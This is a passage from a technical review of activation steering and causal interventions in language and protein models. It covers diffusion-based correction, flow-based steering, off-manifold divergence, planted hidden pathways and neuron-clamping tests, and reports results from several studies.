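Correction can also change behaviour without any steering. Hinjos and Urcelay (*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, 2026) tested this in ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in protein sequences. They repeatedly masked a tenth of a protein, steered the activations at the masked positions and let the model fill the gaps. They kept each activation's length fixed during steering, so that only its direction could become unnatural. The correction used a noise level of 0.7.

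Without any steering, the correction made proteins more hydrophobic (water-repelling) by about 1.8 standard deviations, whether they started high or low in hydrophobicity. If Hinjos and Urcelay had steered only upwards, this drift would have looked like a steering effect. They therefore steered in both directions and measured the difference, which cancels the drift. The sentiment tests by Luo and colleagues are similarly protected against this error because the correction helped with both positive and negative sentiment, but the persona tests steered in only one direction.

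Even with the drift removed, correction made steering much stronger. When the push was about a quarter as long as a typical activation, proteins steered up and proteins steered down differed in hydrophobicity by 3.5 standard deviations with correction and 0.2 without. So denoising doesn't always weaken the effect of a push. Heavy noise may strengthen it by erasing much of the activation's information about which amino acid belongs in the gap, which leaves less to counteract the push. In that case, correction would strengthen steering without repairing the activation.

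Hinjos and Urcelay also used the diffusion model's prediction error to measure how unnatural the activations were. For hydrophobicity, strong steering raised this error from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction brought it back to 0.94. The same network produced both the correction and the error measure, so an independent measure would be more convincing. However, when they fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, proteins from corrected runs produced activations no more natural than those from uncorrected runs. Correction also didn't make the proteins more likely to fold well, which depended mainly on how much of each sequence the procedure had rewritten.

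### Reading concepts from the diffusion model

Luo and colleagues also used the diffusion model to read concepts from activations. They ran each activation through the model and recorded the model's hidden units, which they call meta-neurons. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball, they chose the single unit that best separated the two answers. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one.

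| Source of the single unit | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Activation entry | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neuron in the language model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The meta-neurons' advantage disappeared when the probes could use every unit. Probes on the meta-neurons then scored 0.92 and 0.94, the same as probes on the original activations. The diffusion model therefore concentrates information in single units without making more of it available to the probes.

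Hinjos and Urcelay tested this more closely in the smaller of their two protein models. The best meta-neuron beat the best autoencoder feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts. For 94 of those 104, however, a probe using 20 autoencoder features did as well as the meta-neuron. Meta-neurons are therefore convenient for reading concepts, but these results don't show that the concepts lie along curves.

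### Learning the whole movement

Other methods use a flow to steer, without a separate vector. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network like the generative latent prior but gave it a written description along with each activation, such as "Be helpful". To steer, they use the network to move an activation part of the way towards noise under one description, then back under another. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave an average persona score of 77.7 out of 100, compared with 28.0 for difference-of-means vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version, UniSteer scored 81.8 and the vectors scored 80.7. These averages leave out replies with a coherence score of 40 or less, so they don't measure whether the method kept text fluent.

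Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further from the idea of natural activations. They train a network v to move an unsteered activation h₀ to a steered one in N steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here c is a written description of the concept and T sets the strength. Training rewards the network when the language model predicts text that shows the concept. The objective doesn't require the activations to be natural, so good results don't imply that the steered activations are close to the manifold.

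Flow-based steering performs strongly on AxBench, a steering benchmark. A judge model rates concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For concepts absent from training, flow-based steering scored 1.015 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.113 in the 9-billion one. Prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091, and HyperSteer, an earlier method that generates a steering vector from a description, scored 0.608 and 0.934. The 0.022 lead over prompting in the larger model is too small to mean much, since a different choice of 100 test concepts could shift a score by nearly 0.04.

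Flow-based steering also takes less computation than denoising. With three steps per token, it made generation 1.4 to 1.5 times slower. The denoising correction for the larger Llama takes about 20 passes through a 3.4-billion-parameter network for every token, which is roughly eight times the computation of the language model.

Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering needs curved paths with several steps. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in much the same direction for every concept, and the paths then bent towards a different region for each concept. Using one step instead of three lowered the smaller Gemma model's score from 1.015 to 0.837, which was still better than prompting.

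This is weak evidence about the shape of activation space. The language model receives only the end of the path, so the intermediate points can't affect its output. Taking more steps also applies the network more times, which could help wherever those points lie. Part of the bend may come from the training objective, which penalizes different concepts for having similar velocities. The penalty applies only to the final step, so the paths for different concepts can share a direction without penalty until then. Jin and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty, and plotting its paths would show whether the bend remains.

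## Causal tests of whether leaving the manifold does harm

Most of the experiments so far judged steering by its outputs. But a steered activation can give the right output through computations that the model never performs on ordinary text. An experimenter who takes such a success as evidence of how the model normally works will be wrong. These computations may also behave differently on the next prompt, which matters even to people who only want to control the model.

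### Unnatural combinations of natural activations

Researchers often study a model by activation patching, which means running it on one prompt with part of an activation replaced by its value from another prompt. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result can lie off the manifold even when both activations are natural. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

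Grant and colleagues prove that, for any convex set except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, some combination of two activations in the set falls outside it. Such combinations need not be common. If both activations are drawn at random from the disc, only about 9.5% of combinations fall outside it.

They also measured three common interventions in Llama-based models:

- Mean-difference patching is linear steering with a difference-of-means vector and α = 1.
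- A sparse autoencoder replaces the activation with its reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activation space, chosen so that swapping a few of them between prompts changes the answer as intended.

They compared the altered activations with the natural ones that the interventions were supposed to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations. Such interventions still often change the answer as intended, so leaving the manifold doesn't by itself make an intervention fail.

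### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call this departure from natural activations divergence, and they distinguish a harmless kind from a pernicious one. Divergence v is harmless if the later layers ignore it:

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in a chosen set of activations

where ψ is the computation from the activation h to the output. For a single weight matrix W, this holds whenever Wv = 0. By this definition, it doesn't matter that no prompt could produce the activation, as Mishra and colleagues proved for steered activations in general.

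Later layers also dampen small steps in directions where larger steps have an effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the output barely changes as an activation moves within one region but changes sharply at the region's boundary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found similar plateaus in six models. They rotated early activations towards various directions and recorded the angle at which the effect near the output passed a threshold.

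Directions for concepts such as gender and wealth had a slightly stronger effect than mixtures of two such directions. With the typical fitted value, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a rotation whose sine is about 5% larger to produce the same effect. Random directions showed no such difference. Some displacement is therefore harmless, and how much is harmless depends partly on its direction.

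Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units. The network predicts class A if the sum of the hidden units is positive, and class B otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. One hidden unit computes

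max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four activations. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now predicts A, as intended, but only because the silent unit has switched on with a value of 0.5.

When Grant and colleagues move this activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations, the unit switches off and the network predicts B again. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original success. However, the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The same correction undoes the steering of (0, 0, 1, 1), which had reached A through a unit that natural A activations do use. An average of natural activations may not behave like any of them, which is a risk for every method that steers towards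 a centroid.

Hidden pathways can also cause side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an extra input from the context to the network. The steered activation still gives A when the context input is low, but it gives C once that input exceeds 0.75, whereas natural activations give C only above 1.25. Testing steering only in contexts below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

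### Training interventions to stay near natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss of DAS. For each patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the properties ĥ is supposed to have, such as the same value of the swapped variable. If t is this average, the extra term is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term lowered the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data with ten classes, DAS trained on a version of this term alone had a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was above 99% for both.

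Less divergence was also correlated with better transfer to classes absent from training (R² = 0.73 over 30 training runs), but a 0.025 reduction in the distance corresponded to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The runs used three different combinations of losses, which may have affected transfer independently of divergence.

The extra term penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart. Its target is also an average, so it has the weakness they illustrate with their small network.

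### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions relied on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to an MLP block, u is a direction and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. Half of the units respond when an intervention overshoots in a direction where activations naturally vary a lot. The other half respond to movement in directions where they hardly vary.

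The pathways differ in how they affect the answer:

- Silent pathways use new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacked pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model chooses a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet", which needs "are". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They counted a success as coming from the wrong mechanism if the answer flipped back when they switched off the planted pathways.

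They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these cases. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and, separately, to a local tangent space estimated by PCA on 30 neighbours. They scored each measure by AUROC, with wrong-mechanism successes as positives and genuine successes as negatives. Guessing gives 0.5.

On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than successes through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small movement can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

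This result depends partly on looking only at successful interventions. Across all interventions, including failures, the distance to the nearest natural activation predicted fairly well whether a pathway had supplied most of the preference for the chosen answer, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 for silent, hijacked and distributed pathways. Moving further makes hidden pathways more likely to matter, but the distance doesn't identify which correct answers came from them. The result may also depend on the strength of the planted pathways. Liu and Chen made them strong enough for a modest overshoot to shift the answer, and weaker pathways might need larger movements.

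### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen got much better results by testing what the later layers do with the activation. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range of values that it takes at the last token when the model naturally gives the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared:

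HPC = max(0, s(D − D′)) / median |D₀|

Here D is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, s is the sign of D, D′ is the same difference with clamping, and D₀ is the difference on a natural prompt. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. An HPC of 1 means that clamping removed as much preference as the model typically has without intervention. HPC is 0 if the divergence has no effect on the later layers.

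The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones across the four models and two tasks. In the last column, Liu and Chen projected the later activations onto a flat space fitted to their 30 nearest natural neighbours, then clamped the projected activations.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
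|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacked | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Success on silent pathways is nearly automatic, because a new unit's natural range is zero and clamping switches it off. Hijacked and distributed pathways are a somewhat better test, but they also push single neurons outside their ranges. In-range pathways keep every neuron within its range, and clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but it failed on Qwen's pronouns, where it scored 0.48.

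Liu and Chen also measured how unusual the later activations were, without clamping anything. This scored 0.57 to 0.94 on the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, generally worse than clamping. Unusual activity is therefore a weaker warning than evidence that the answer depends on that activity. Still, the success of projection suggests that the shape of natural activations can help find hidden pathways if one looks at later layers as well as the intervention layer. A diffusion model that corrects the steered activation at a single layer doesn't check later layers.

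### Training can favour hidden pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described how a search for an effective direction can find the wrong one. Suppose the natural activations for two answers are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The later layers ignore the first coordinate, even though it differs between the answers. The second coordinate could change the answer but is always zero on natural inputs.

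Patching the whole activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0) has no effect. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 moves (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which activates the dormant coordinate and can change the answer. This step is 0.71 long, shorter than the distance of 1 between the two natural activations, so a patch can activate a hidden pathway without being unusually large.

Experiments with planted pathways confirm that training finds such directions when they are available. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. On verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen.

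In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then penalised DAS when later activations strayed from a flat space fitted to natural ones. On pronouns, the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a natural route had been available even when DAS used the planted pathways. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the natural signal, it still succeeded on 17–41% of prompts with the penalty, and at least 92% of those successes relied on the planted pathways.

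Models without planted pathways show a related effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared patching learned directions with patching the whole activation. For movie reviews in a small Qwen model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the learned direction contributes 3 and the total is 1, the rest must contribute −2. Patching only the learned direction leaves out this opposing effect.

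Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the training objective, from making the answer as likely as possible to matching the effect of the whole patch. Like the original objective, methods that train steering to produce a target behaviour, such as Jin and colleagues' flow, reward a strong effect. They may therefore be more likely than difference-of-means vectors to use hidden pathways, though Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering.

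### Interventions in unmodified models

Liu and Chen found little sign of hidden pathways when ordinary interventions succeeded in the original models. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1, the threshold they used to look for such pathways. The share was at most 0.2% for mean-difference patches, which they scaled to as much as five times the difference of means.

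The exception came from DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, after Liu and Chen had barred it from the main direction of variation (or the top four) and from the direction that DAS normally finds. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1, as did 12% to 14% on pronouns. All of these successes came from interventions at the last token, which pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. The activations were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local tangent space as full patches at the same place. Unlike in the successes through planted pathways, distance and suspicious later activity went together here. But without a planted pathway to switch off, nobody can confirm that these answers came from the wrong mechanism.

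The low numbers elsewhere rule out only some kinds of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions, largely by changing attention, could change the answer even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Clamping neurons could miss such cases.

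### Large steering vectors and natural targets

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested more directly whether steering has to reproduce a natural activation. The researchers used function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen had to turn verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. In the prompts to be steered, they shuffled the answers among the examples so the examples no longer showed the task.

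For comparison, they patched in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the steering layer and at every later layer. They counted the resulting gain in preference for the right answer as 100%.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
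| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At their usual strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering therefore worked without recreating the natural activation, which had almost no effect on its own.

This doesn't mean that natural activations are generally ineffective. Shih and colleagues changed only the last token's activation, early in the network. The earlier tokens still held the shuffled examples, so later layers may have reintroduced the wrong task from them. The researchers also chose the tasks, layers and strengths because they produced a strong steering effect, and they measured the preference for one answer, not the quality of longer text.

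They contrasted these vectors with an edit that does change the information the model uses to compute its answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Editing a 16-dimensional part of one activation changed the model's internal record of the state but not the written text. In the two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. The result also changed with the next move, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

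The same test works for weekdays. If an edit changes Monday to Thursday before the model adds two days, the answer should be Saturday, or Sunday if the model adds three. Engels and colleagues came close to this test when they intervened on the weekday circle in early layers, because the model still had to do the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered after the model had probably worked out the answer, so their results can't show whether it would use the new day in a calculation.

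### Consequences for curved steering

Following a fitted curve keeps an activation near natural ones, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses its natural mechanism. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often stayed closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one. Low naturalness energy doesn't guarantee the natural mechanism either, because it depends only on the model's outputs. Staying close also isn't always necessary, since later layers ignore some displacement and the function vectors worked far from their natural targets.

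These results don't refute the claim that leaving the manifold ruins text. Planting pathways shows what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways arise naturally. Both tasks in the benchmark have one-word answers, and the comparison of successes leaves out failed interventions, so the comparison would not include strong steering that made a model repeat itself for a paragraph. Xu and colleagues' assumption that distance from the manifold is the main cause of lost capability still lacks a direct causal test.

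The closest evidence on capability comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*. They studied steering that adds a vector r to an attention head's queries, which determine how much attention each earlier token gets. This changes the attention score of token j by

λ r·kⱼ / √d

where λ is the steering strength, kⱼ is the token's key and d is the length of the key. Strong steering moved attention away from the few tokens that the model relied on for reasoning and retrieval. Removing the parts of r most responsible for this shift, in the heads most prone to it, cut the loss of capability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. Much of the damage therefore came from a specific change in what the model attended to. The researchers didn't need to return the queries to a manifold to repair it, although their result covers only steering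 of queries.

Clamping could similarly test why ordinary steering harms fluency. An experimenter would steer strongly enough to degrade the text, then clamp later neurons to their ranges when the model writes fluent text with the same property. If fluency returned and the property remained, the damage would depend on neurons leaving their natural range. Comparing straight and curved steering with equally strong effects would then show whether the curve avoids that damage. If the text stayed broken with every neuron in range, the cause could be an unusual combination of neuron values, a change in attention, or too much of the intended behaviour.
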